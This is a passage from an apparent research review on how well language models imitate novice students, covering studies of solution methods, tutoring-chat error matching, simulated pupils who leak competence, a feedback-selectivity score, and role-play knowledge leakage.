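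A standard method is to subtract the rule for one term from the rule for the next. This gives *aₙ₊₁ = 4aₙ* from the second term on, so the second term must also be 4 times the first. Since *a₂ = 3t + 1*, this means *3t + 1 = 4t*, so *t = 1*.

One student worked out the first three terms, *t*, *3t + 1* and *12t + 4*, and required equal ratios between them:

*t(12t + 4) = (3t + 1)²*

The solutions are *t* = 1 and *t* = −1/3. The student rejected the second because it makes *a₂* zero, and concluded that *t* = 1. This value is correct, but three terms can't prove that the whole sequence is geometric. Another student rewrote the rule in terms of sums, *Sₙ₊₁ = 4Sₙ + 1*, substituted the formula for the sum of a geometric sequence and also got *t* = 1, but left out most of the justification.

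These three routes lead to the same number, but the student who used three terms shows a novice habit of generalising from a few cases. Finding out whether models in a student's role share that habit would require counting how often each route appears in both sets of solutions. Mao and colleagues studied the errors and did not sort the solutions by route.

### Fewer kinds of error, or fewer solvers?

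Mao and colleagues extracted 278 faulty passages from the students' work and 328 from the models' and compared their embeddings. The models' errors formed tighter groups and lay closer together, with an average distance to their nearest neighbours of 0.114, compared with 0.176 for the students' errors.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers built the sets. For each problem, the 16 human answers came from 16 different students, while the 16 artificial answers came from only seven models, which each answered two or three times. A model that answers the same question twice may well repeat its mistake. Three of the seven models also belonged to one family, Qwen. When the researchers removed that family, the models' errors were still closer together than the students', but the ratio of the models' distance to the students' rose from 0.65 to 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference.

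Another test measured how predictable each step was. The researchers gave a language model the solution so far and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token in the actual next step. The average was 0.33 for the models' faulty passages and 0.11 for the students'. Students seem to make jumps that a language model does not predict.

To check whether the low score was only a matter of style, Mao and colleagues had a model rewrite the students' steps in textbook language while keeping the reasoning and the mistakes. If informal wording had caused the low score, the rewriting should have raised it, but the score fell from 0.11 to 0.06. They take this as evidence that the gap goes beyond style. But a measure of reasoning alone should not have changed, because the rewriting was supposed to preserve the reasoning. The score evidently depends on wording as well. The researchers had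 also used software to transcribe and correct the students' handwriting, a step the models' answers did not need.

The difference in variety is probably still real to some extent, since it also appeared with a second embedding model and with two other models as predictors. The study does not show that the high-school role caused this difference, because it includes no answers from the same models without the role.

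### Matching a student's next move in a tutoring chat

A tutoring conversation allows a stricter comparison, because a researcher can stop it at any point and check whether the model does what the student did next. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of prompting a model to reply as the student would, using 382 chats between human tutors and middle-school students who were each working on a multiple-choice maths question.

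The plain prompt gave GPT-4.1 a few simple guidelines on how students behave. Other versions added a personality profile of the student or a similar conversation as an example. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, got a description of the scoring criteria. The last version summarized how the student behaved in the current conversation, including parts that had not happened yet.

Four of the seven measures are the most useful here. The first is whether the model's reply was the same kind of move as the student's, such as giving an answer or asking for information. The second is whether the model and the student were both right or both wrong. The third, the error score, is how often the model made the same mistake as the student on turns where the student made one. The fourth is the cosine similarity between the two texts.

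| Prompt | Same move | Same correctness | Same error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Personality profile | 53% | 60% | 3% | 0.57 |
| Example conversation | 51% | 60% | 3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 mini with criteria | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Summary of this student | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.60 |

With the plain prompt, the model repeated a student's mistake about once in 50 chances. The prompted models usually failed to match the error because they answered correctly rather than making a different mistake. Their scores for correctness were still respectable because real students are right more often than not in these chats, so a model that is nearly always right will often agree with them.

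The summary raised the error score to 19%, which is still low for a model that was told about the student in advance. In work by Zengaffinen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a fitting wrong answer 92% of the time when given a description of one specific error. With a summary of a whole conversation, the model must also decide which mistake to make at which point, and this seems to be harder than producing the mistake.

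The replies also differed in tone. Those based on an example conversation averaged 10.9 words, while the students' averaged 4.1. When a tutor told a student to enter an answer if happy with it, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that named the option. Small models that the researchers trained on student chats came much closer to the students' wording, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.74, but matched only 5% to 8% of the students' errors.

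Three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths checked a sample of 190 turns. They found that the plain prompt matched 4% of the errors and the summary matched 24%, so automatic grading did not cause the low scores. Even a perfect simulation would not score 100%, because another real student in the same conversation would often say something else. Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high such a simulation would score.

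Beginners' programs show a similar gap. In *ParaStudent*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models the earlier attempts of students in an introductory Python course at Berkeley and had the models write the next attempt. On problems assigned in both semesters studied, the share of automatic tests that GPT-5's program passed differed from the student's by 61 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's programs presumably passed more tests than the students' did, since a strong model has little trouble with first-year exercises.

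Niousha and colleagues also compared the length of the programs and the depth and width of their syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest inside each other. GPT-5's programs differed from the students' by 3.5 lines on average. Differences in these measures can reflect a change of algorithm, but they can also reflect other changes. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* with a loop has a different tree from one that uses *n(n + 1)/2*, but adding a check that *n* is positive before the loop also changes the tree.

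### Pupils with an assigned procedure

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) comes closest to checking method directly. It examines simulated pupils that teachers and trainee teachers use to practise asking questions. Each pupil's description specifies a way of working as well as a level. The third-grader Raphael always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so for 325 − 74 he gets 351 instead of 251. A first-grader adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first.

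For some questions, the answer alone shows whether the model is following the pupil's procedure. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, Raphael's method should have given 315, because he would subtract the 2 from the 3 in the tens column. The simulated pupil gave the correct answer, 295, which does not follow Raphael's method. On 87 − 34, the correct method and Raphael's both give 53, so the answer would not have shown which one the model used. For the first-grader, a checker always has to read the steps. Asked for 2 + 6, this pupil should start at 2 and count up to 8. Starting at 6 gives the same answer but uses a shortcut that the description rules out.

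Human checkers found 488 departures from the pupil descriptions in 3,339 remarks, or about one for every seven remarks. The researchers had picked transcripts with at least one departure, so the usual rate must be lower. They then sorted the departures into categories, using four language models for most of the classification. The largest category was competence leakage in the form of knowledge or procedures that the pupil should not have had. It made up 67% of the departures in the subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in the addition lesson. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil noticed or corrected a mistake that it was supposed to keep making. These two categories, in which the pupil showed too much ability, together made up less than half of the departures in the addition lesson.

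Xu and colleagues gave several models the questions from earlier cases of leakage. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played Raphael, departed from the description in 62% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the question. When the earlier conversation was included, the rate rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on how the researchers presented it. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions the model had already failed. The increase is consistent with the think-aloud study, where extra context also moved the model further from a novice.

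This research tests whether a model can keep to an explicit method. A prompt that only tells the model to act like a novice lets it choose its own method, and these transcripts include no comparison with a neutral prompt.

### An experiment to fill the gap

No published study in physics, mathematics, circuits or programming appears to have counted how often a model uses each solution method under a novice prompt and under a neutral one. SCALAR varied the role and scored the solutions, but did not sort them by method. The physics benchmark *PhySense* (2025) varied instructions about method, such as hints about the relevant principle or an instruction to avoid computation, but did not include a novice role.

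Such an experiment needs problems with at least two workable routes that real novices and experts choose at different rates. The sliding block problem is one. Another is a bridge circuit of five equal resistors, where one resistor joins the midpoints of two parallel branches. A solver can write equations for every loop, or notice that by symmetry no current flows through the middle resistor and ignore it. A programming task could be to check a list for duplicates, either by comparing every pair of items or by recording the items already seen. A pilot study with people would have to confirm that novices and experts choose routes at different rates on each problem.

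The prompts should be identical except for the role, and none should ask for mistakes. Srivatsa and colleagues offer a template: their mildest student prompt was their neutral prompt plus one instruction to act as an average student. Besides a neutral prompt and a novice prompt, the experiment would need an expert role, an irrelevant role such as a person with a favourite colour, and a tone-only prompt that asks for a beginner's wording but doesn't specify a method. If the novice and tone-only prompts produced the same mix of methods, the novice role would be changing only the tone.

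Because a model's answers vary, each prompt needs many runs. Suppose the model uses energy in 80% of its answers to the block problem under the neutral prompt. The researchers would need about 80 runs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 300 to detect a drop to 70%. They should spread these runs over a few dozen problems, since an effect on a single problem may come from that problem's wording.

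The people who classify the methods should not know which prompt produced a solution, and hesitant wording would reveal it. Cao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning*, show that thinking and language can be separated. Trainee teachers had complained that a simulated fifth-grader was "too smart" and talked too much. The researchers turned such complaints into separate criteria for thinking, such as the scope of the pupil's knowledge, and for language, such as formal terms.

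To classify solutions blind, a model could first reduce each one to a bare list of equations and steps. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer used similar instructions, telling the model to describe the visible work without correcting or judging it. A person should check a sample of the lists against the original solutions, in case the model made a novice's steps neater than they were.

Two people should then classify each solution independently. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one method is common. If both label 80% of solutions as energy and the rest as forces, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 90% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

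Finally, the experiment needs real students at the level named in the prompt, and some experts, who solve the same problems in writing. Without them, a change in method can't count as a change towards novices. Suppose 30% of students use energy, 60% use forces and 10% do something else. The distance between two such mixes is half the sum of the differences:

*d = ½ Σₘ |p(m) − s(m)|*

Here *p(m)* is the share of the model's answers that use method *m*, and *s(m)* is the share of students' answers that do. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no method in common. A model that uses energy in 80% of neutral answers and forces in 20% is at a distance of 0.5 from these students. If the novice prompt gives 60% energy, 35% forces and 5% other methods, the distance falls to 0.3, so the model's choice of methods has become more like the students'. If the prompt instead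 gives 95% energy and 5% forces, it has also changed the model's choice of methods, but the distance has grown to 0.65.

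## Whether a pretended misconception survives a teacher's feedback

A student who holds a wrong rule should react to a teacher's correction differently from a solver who is only pretending to hold it. Suppose a child with the same wrong subtraction rule as Raphael works out 182 − 125 (the right answer is 57). The ones column gives 5 − 2 = 3, the tens column 8 − 2 = 6 and the hundreds column 1 − 1 = 0, so the child answers 63. If the teacher says only that 63 is wrong, the child can recheck each column and find nothing to change, since 5 − 2 is 3. The child has a reason to give a different answer only when the teacher explains that the 5 must be subtracted from the 2, which means borrowing a ten.

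In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan turned this idea into a test for language models. They gave a model a problem and a wrong answer, told it to respond as the student, and varied the teacher's feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception on a similar topic, and generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

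The table shows how a child with the wrong subtraction rule might respond. The researchers used the generic comment, and the other two are invented.

| Feedback | Teacher's comment | Reply that fits the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | You took the smaller digit from the larger. When the top digit is too small, borrow a ten. | Borrows, gets 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5, and answers 57 |
| Misaligned | After you borrow a ten, remember to make the tens digit one smaller. | Keeps 63 and says "but I didn't borrow anything" |
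| Generic | That's not the right answer. Can you try again? | Keeps 63, or can't see what is wrong |

The misaligned comment would suit a child who borrows for the ones column but forgets to reduce the 8 to 7, and so gets 67. But it makes little sense to a child who never borrows.

### The Selective Flip Score

Do and colleagues count a flip whenever the reply ends with the correct answer. Write *F_T*, *F_M* and *F_G* for the share of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The Selective Flip Score is

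*SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)*

A student who always switches to the right answer after targeted feedback, and never after other feedback, scores 1. A model that gives the right answer whatever the teacher says scores 1 − ½(1 + 1) = 0. A model that never changes its wrong answer also scores 0, so the score is hard to interpret without the three rates used to calculate it.

The two control comments make the test informative. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated students partly on how readily they move to the right answer under a tutor's guidance, but it includes no irrelevant guidance for comparison. A model that changes its answer after any comment could therefore score very well on that measure. In that paper, GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate particular chess players scored 0.72 for following guidance but only 0.23 for predicting the players' own moves.

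### Seven models in the role of a mistaken student

Do and colleagues used about 1,000 problems from each of two sources. The first is *MalruleLib* (2026), in which Chen, Liu and Sonkar turned 101 documented wrong rules in mathematics into programs that produce the matching wrong answers. The second is the learning platform Eedi, whose multiple-choice questions have wrong options labelled with misconceptions.

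The prompt told the model it was a student learning maths, had worked on the problem and believed its answer was correct. The teacher commented, then asked what the student now thought the answer was. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the tested models, wrote the targeted and misaligned comments, with instructions not to reveal the answer. It also classified the replies.

The first four columns of figures are for the *MalruleLib* problems. The last column gives the score on the Eedi questions.

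| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score | Score on Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
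| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer 93% of the time after a comment that contained no help, and explaining the misconception added only three percentage points. The two Llama models were slightly more selective, but their scores were still close to zero.

Even those scores overstate how much the models reacted to the right explanation. A little algebra splits the score into two parts:

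*SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)*

The first part measures whether the model distinguishes the right explanation from the wrong one. The second measures whether it flips more after any detailed comment than after a bare "wrong". For Llama 3.3 70B, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.08, so most of its score comes from reacting to detail. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two parts are about equal. A weaker solver may get some help from a comment on the same topic. The misaligned comment in the subtraction example, for example, mentions borrowing even though it doesn't fit the child's mistake.

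Do and colleagues also found that models better at solving the problems were less selective. They measured problem-solving ability by the flip rate after generic feedback, which had a strong negative correlation with the score. Some of this correlation is built in, because the score subtracts that same flip rate. The flip rates in the table support the conclusion more directly, since the models that could correct the answer without help did so after every kind of comment. Size mattered less, since Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the seven, flipped more than 90% of the time in all three conditions.

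A second prompt asked the model to consider whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem. This raised the Llama models' scores on the *MalruleLib* problems to 0.14, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on Eedi fell to 0.08. None of the other five models scored above 0.02 on either collection.

### Re-solving in a student's voice

Do and colleagues sorted the model's replies into six categories. In few of them, the model changed its answer just to agree with the teacher, as in "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57." Far more often, it explained what had gone wrong and worked out the correct answer, whether or not the teacher's comment had been relevant. They call this re-solving, meaning that the model drops the pretended belief and computes the right answer from its own knowledge.

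One example shows the basis for the explanation. An account holds *x* dollars, and the problem asks for *x* when |*x* + 1| = −14. No number works, but the student answered 13. The targeted comment pointed out that an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned comment said that the bars enclose the whole expression, so the student can't handle *x* and the 1 separately.

After the misaligned comment, Qwen3-80B Thinking replied that it had totally forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and that the equation therefore had no solution. The teacher had not mentioned this fact, which the model presented as the student's own realisation.

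The models may have given up the misconception so easily because they had never committed to it. To test this, the researchers had each model explain the wrong answer in one sentence before the teacher commented. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that another model judged coherent and close to the intended misconception. They still dropped these explanations after the feedback and solved the problem correctly, and their scores stayed low. Qwen3-4B gave poor explanations, and the extra step led to more confused replies and new wrong answers.

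These results count against the changed-method account, in which the role makes the model work as a novice would. A model using the smaller-from-larger rule would get 63 again on a second try. The staged-error account fits better, because it predicts that the right answer will return after almost any hint. It does not fit exactly, because the researchers supplied the errors instead of having the models invent them. The replies after feedback also look like restyling, because they give a correct solution in the voice of a student who has just understood something.

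### The misconception the models never saw

A reasonable objection to this test is that Do and colleagues gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which the models had to guess.

The cause of the answer 63 is fairly easy to guess, but other answers have several possible causes. A student who ignores the minus sign in |*x* + 1| = −14 and drops the bars gets *x* + 1 = 14, so *x* = 13. A student who ignores the minus sign and also moves the 1 outside the bars gets |*x*| + 1 = 14, and may again answer 13. The comment that the researchers counted as misaligned would be relevant to the second student. Chen, Liu and Sonkar report that nine models were worse at predicting the answer a misconception leads to than at solving the problems, and that seeing the student's working helped. A single wrong answer gives a model less information than the working does.

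The prompt also didn't say that the student was weak or confused. A good student who makes a careless slip and hears "that's not the right answer" will often find the slip and correct it. A model playing this student changes its answer every time while staying in the role.

The objection weakens the results for misaligned feedback more than the other results. Generic feedback doesn't match any misconception, whatever the model had guessed, and five of the seven models still flipped more than 90% of the time. The test in which the models explained their answers first also partly answers the objection, because it put a description of the faulty reasoning in the conversation. But the explanation was only one sentence long, and the model wrote it to account for an answer it had not worked out.

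### What children do after "please try again"

A score of 1 may also be too high a standard, because real children sometimes correct themselves without a diagnosis. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) compared two versions of a program that gave a class of nine-year-olds subtraction practice. After a mistake, one version named the likely cause, and could recognise many errors, including taking the smaller digit from the larger. The other version sounded a warning tone and displayed "Bad luck, please try again".

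Each child had two half-hour sessions, with written tests before and after. Both groups improved. The group that received diagnoses got rid of significantly more of its faulty procedures, and most of that difference came from children who had started out badly. One of them went from 5 correct answers out of 30 to all 30. This group's test scores also rose more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

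Even the plain version gave the children some help. It made them enter the correct digit before going on, and it normally explained the standard method after three mistakes on a sum. The tests measured learning over two sessions, not replies to a single comment, so they don't give flip rates to compare with the models'. Still, the diagnosis seems to have been helpful but not necessary, and the program itself accounted for most of the improvement. Nicolson also describes earlier algebra studies by Sleeman and colleagues, in which tutors who only retaught the correct method were as effective as tutors who explained the error.

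Do and colleagues did not give their test to real students, so it is unclear what score a class would get. The score would probably be well below 1, at least for students who sometimes make careless mistakes. But weak students would be unlikely to reach the right answer 93% of the time after being told only that they were wrong.

### Training a model to keep its mistake

Since prompting had so little effect, Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to change their answers selectively in response to feedback. GPT-4o mini wrote several thousand sample replies for each collection of problems. In these replies, the student understood and corrected the mistake after targeted feedback, but kept the old answer, defended it or expressed confusion after misaligned or generic feedback.

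Fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) on these samples raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on the *MalruleLib* problems and by 0.250 on Eedi. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.447 on *MalruleLib* and by 0.090 on Eedi. The researchers suggest the Eedi misconceptions are harder to tell apart because the categories are finer.

They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give replies that earn higher rewards. A flip earned +1 after targeted feedback and −0.5 after either of the other kinds, and keeping a wrong answer earned the opposite amounts. Over one comment of each kind, a model that always flips or never flips earns a total of 0, while one that flips only after targeted feedback earns 2. The average reward over the three comments is two-thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so maximising one maximises the other. In three of the four combinations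 of model and collection, this training made the model flip more often after targeted feedback but not after misaligned feedback.

The gains also carried over when the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other. But the generic comment was the same sentence throughout training and testing. A model that learned only to keep its answer after that sentence, and flipped after everything else, would score 1 − ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. The fine-tuned models must have learned more, because they also flipped less often after misaligned feedback, but some of the gain could still come from recognising the sentence.

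Nicolson suggests that when weak pupils hear only that they are wrong, they may invent a faulty "patch" for their method that produces a new wrong answer. The researchers discarded replies of this kind from the training samples, so the trained student is more consistent than some real pupils.

A selective model can also score well without holding the wrong belief, by working out what went wrong in the answer and checking whether the teacher's comment addresses it. That is closer to a teacher's skill than a pupil's. The score measures how answers change and does not directly measure the model's beliefs, as Do and colleagues point out. Training may therefore make the model better at pretending to be mistaken, which could be enough for a trainee teacher who needs a pupil to practise on.

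### Pupils whose profile states the wrong rule

Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils with detailed profiles, so the objection about the missing misconception doesn't apply. The profile of one pupil, Raphael, describes his subtraction rule column by column. It also includes that he knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, so he gets 18 − 9 = 9 right. For 28 − 9 he uses his rule, taking 8 from 9 and bringing down the 2, and gets 21.

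The profile also specifies that if a teacher tries to teach borrowing, Raphael can follow directions for the moment but returns to his own method on the next problem. He is meant to keep his misconception even after a good explanation, because the exercise is for teachers to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking. Do and colleagues use a different standard, in which the ideal student learns from targeted feedback.

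Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence leakage. Raphael's correct answer to a teacher's problem, 325 − 30, is an example of knowledge leakage. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices a mistake it should not be able to see, or learns when it should not. When a teacher offered Raphael a hint, he replied that he thought he "went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time". According to his profile, he should have said he was doing it right.

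His reply almost copies the rule in the profile, but presents it as a diagnosis. A written misconception gives the model both a procedure to follow and the words to describe that procedure as a mistake. A child who subtracts this way doesn't see it as an error, so the reply is hard to reconcile with a changed method. In some REVERSO answers, the weak student similarly labelled its own slip a miscalculation.

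Simulated pupils can also show too little ability. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know. His rule gives 150, because he would take the 2 from the 7 in the tens column and bring down the 1. To portray Raphael accurately, the model has to give an answer larger than the number it started from, without showing surprise.

### How often the pupils slip

In the 130 transcripts that Xu and colleagues examined, departures from the profile made up 19% of the pupil's remarks in the first-grade addition lesson, 14% in Raphael's subtraction lesson and 9% in a fifth-grade science lesson. The researchers chose only transcripts with departures, so these shares don't measure how often a simulated pupil departs from its profile in an ordinary conversation.

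A study from ETS, the testing organisation where two of the researchers work, gives a better idea of the ordinary rate. It covered all 28 conversations between educators and Neil, a simulated third-grader who thought that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction. Of his replies, 93.3% fitted his profile, so about one in 15 did not. If such slips were independent, about two-thirds of 15-reply conversations would still contain at least one. Neil's task differed from Raphael's because the educators were supposed to teach him to compare fractions correctly.

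Even in the transcripts chosen for their lapses, most remarks raised no objection, so models can evidently follow a written wrong procedure much of the time. This is a kind of change in method, at least in the written steps, but it comes from a detailed description of the procedure, not from being told to act like a third-grader. The models can also still use the correct method, and they return to it unpredictably. The staged-error account therefore still fits these pupils best, although a detailed profile can make the staged errors fairly consistent.

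### The same question with and without the conversation

Xu and colleagues tested models on the questions that had led to leakage in the subtraction and science lessons, using four settings with three runs in each. The model received the profile in every setting. In the first, it received only the teacher's question besides the profile. In the second and third, it also received the original conversation, either pasted into its instructions or replayed turn by turn. In the fourth, the model generated its own side of the conversation from the beginning, while another model adjusted the teacher's lines to keep them coherent.

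The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the pupils originally, departed from the profile again.

| Setting | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation generated afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The question alone also gave the lowest rate in four of the five model configurations tested. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation the model has to respond to the teacher while keeping up the misconception, and these demands can conflict. Another possibility is that earlier slips in a transcript make later ones more likely, since a language model continues the text it has been given.

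The choice of questions could also produce part of this pattern. The questions were chosen because GPT-5.3-chat had slipped on them in the middle of these conversations, so replaying a conversation recreates the conditions of the original slip. This selection would miss any questions on which the model slips only when they are asked alone. The lower rate for newly generated conversations fits this concern. The concern is weaker for the other models, because their slips did not determine which questions were chosen.

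The samples were also small. The subtraction percentages correspond to 37, 54, 53 and 42 departures out of 60 answers, which suggests 20 questions with three runs each. The science percentages fit 17 questions. Four language models classified most of the answers, and when people reviewed about 200 answers on which at least three of the models had agreed, they agreed with that classification 81% of the time. The rise from 61.7% to 90.0% is too large for some misclassifications to erase, but they may account for smaller differences in the table.

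More capable models generally departed from the profiles less often. This need not contradict the finding by Do and colleagues that better solvers are less selective, because the two tests involve different tasks. With a detailed profile, a capable model can do well by following instructions carefully. When the prompt gives only a wrong answer, the same model has no procedure to follow and can easily find the correct solution.

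### Reasoning effort and staying in role

Longer reasoning could help a model stay in role by giving it more room to check its profile before it replies, or make this harder by giving it more room to work out the right answer. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to none and to high. High effort led to slightly fewer departures in both lessons with the question alone, but to more in all three settings with a conversation. This is the cleanest comparison in their study, since only the effort changed and neither version had been used to choose the questions.

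Other evidence on simulated students points the same way but is weaker. Do and colleagues found Qwen3-80B Thinking less selective than its Instruct version, but both scored 0.01 on each collection, so the difference is tiny. In the tutoring chats studied by Scarlatos and colleagues, the reasoning model GPT-5 mini repeated the fewest student errors, but its prompt also differed from those of the GPT-4.1 versions, so its reasoning may not be the cause. In An and colleagues' algebra test, the simulated struggling student stopped making mistakes when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

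Role-play outside education gives more mixed results. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) compared 17 models on six role-play tests. Step-by-step reasoning was more likely to lower scores than raise them on four of the tests, and it improved scores on the other two. A closer look at one small model suggested that reasoning lowered scores by taking attention away from the role and by making the language more formal and structured. More formal language is a change in tone, so a lower score on these tests does not necessarily mean that a character knew too much.

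Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, directly measured how often a model playing a character used knowledge the character shouldn't have. In some scenes, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two people say in Spanish where an object is hidden, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. Zhang estimated the rate of guessing from the share of replies that named the twin's details, and subtracted it from the share that named the right ones.

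When 11 models with downloadable weights played characters who heard a language they didn't know, the characters acted on what was said at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. Yet when asked outside the role, ten of the models correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand. These models could describe the limits of the role but didn't keep to them, much like the models that explained a misconception and then dropped it.

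Reasoning made little difference to most of these models. Across the seven that Zhang tested with reasoning switched on, the average rate for foreign speech hardly changed. For speech out of earshot it fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. One model got worse, and its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still gave the companion the wallet's location.

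The proprietary models did much better. Five of the six rarely leaked, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of guessing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 26 points above guessing, but high reasoning effort reduced this to 3, and the model could still repeat what its character was allowed to know. So reasoning can help a model avoid leaking, and some leading models from 2026 avoid it without much reasoning.

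This might mean that current leading models would also do better on the feedback test than the seven open models, none of which has more than 120 billion weights. But Zhang tested an easier kind of ignorance. A character who doesn't understand Spanish only has to leave something out, and can truthfully say "I didn't catch that". Raphael has to answer 351 for 325 − 74, and then keep using the same wrong rule on every new problem while a teacher questions him about it. More reasoning may help a model leave things out, because it can check what the character knows before answering, but with Raphael it gives the model more chances to reach the correct answer, 251.

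## Roles that change a model's choices as well as its words

The answer to 325 − 74 is 251, and a model playing Raphael can return to it at any moment. Many decisions, however, have no right answer. For example, someone choosing between two slot machines can sensibly stay with the one that has paid well or try the other again. If a model answers only "1" or "2", a role can't change its wording, so it can affect only the choice.

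### Two slot machines at different ages

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, on a game with two slot machines. At the start of each game, the researchers drew each machine's average payout at random from a wide bell curve centered on zero. Individual payouts varied a little around that average. The model had ten turns to win as much as it could. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and payouts, then asked which machine it would choose if it were, for example, a 4-year-old. The researchers ran 12,000 games for each age, spread over six wordings of the role.

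A player may choose a machine because it looks better so far, which is called exploiting, or because its payouts are still uncertain, which is called directed exploring. To tell these apart, the researchers calculated what an ideal learner would believe at each turn: an estimate *μ* of each machine's average payout and an uncertainty *σ* about that estimate. They then measured how far each difference between the machines predicted the model's choice:

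*P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂RU)*, where *V = μ₁ − μ₂* and *RU = σ₁ − σ₂*

The function *Φ* turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. The weight *β₁* measures exploiting and *β₂* measures directed exploring.

Suppose machine 1 has an estimate of 4 and an uncertainty of 1, while machine 2 is untried, with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. Then *V* is 4 and *RU* is −9. A player with *β₁* = 0.3 who ignores uncertainty (*β₂* = 0) chooses machine 1 with probability *Φ(1.2)*, or 88%. If *β₂* is 0.1, the sum drops to 0.3 and the probability to 62%, so this player tries machine 2 much more often.

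Between the ages of 2 and 20, older roles exploited more (a slope of 0.04 for age) and explored less (a slope of −0.03). This agrees in direction with psychological research in which children explore uncertain options more than adults do. Older roles in this range also won more (a slope of 0.17), but from 20 to 60 age had no significant effect on winnings. Salewski and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with the larger Llama 2 70B, and the effect of age on winnings was stronger, at 0.26.

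Every prompt named an age, so the differences can't come from just having a role. They are small, though, and with this many games even a slight tendency is statistically significant. Carelessness alone is also unlikely to explain them, because choosing at random more often would move both weights towards zero, and the younger roles had a higher weight on uncertainty. Carelessness could explain that higher weight only if the older roles had a negative one, meaning that they avoided the less familiar machine. The researchers did not have children play the same games, so the study shows a change in the expected direction but not whether its size was realistic.

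Another experiment in the paper shows that a change in wording can also remove information. The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe 196 kinds of car in the role of people of different ages, and deleted the cars' names from the descriptions. An image-recognition program then matched photographs to the descriptions. It was right about 4% of the time with descriptions written in the role of a 2-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those written in the role of a 20-year-old. The 2-year-old descriptions of different cars were much alike, so they gave the program little information for telling the cars apart.

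### Children who don't understand false beliefs

*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in child roles on a task from developmental psychology. In one version, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for it. Children under about four tend to name the object's real location, because they don't take the character's false belief into account.

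The researchers simulated 1,296 children aged one to six. With both models, the older simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language. GPT-4 can pass such tests without a child role, since GPT-4 models matched or outperformed people at identifying false beliefs in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The younger simulated children's mistakes therefore probably came from the role.

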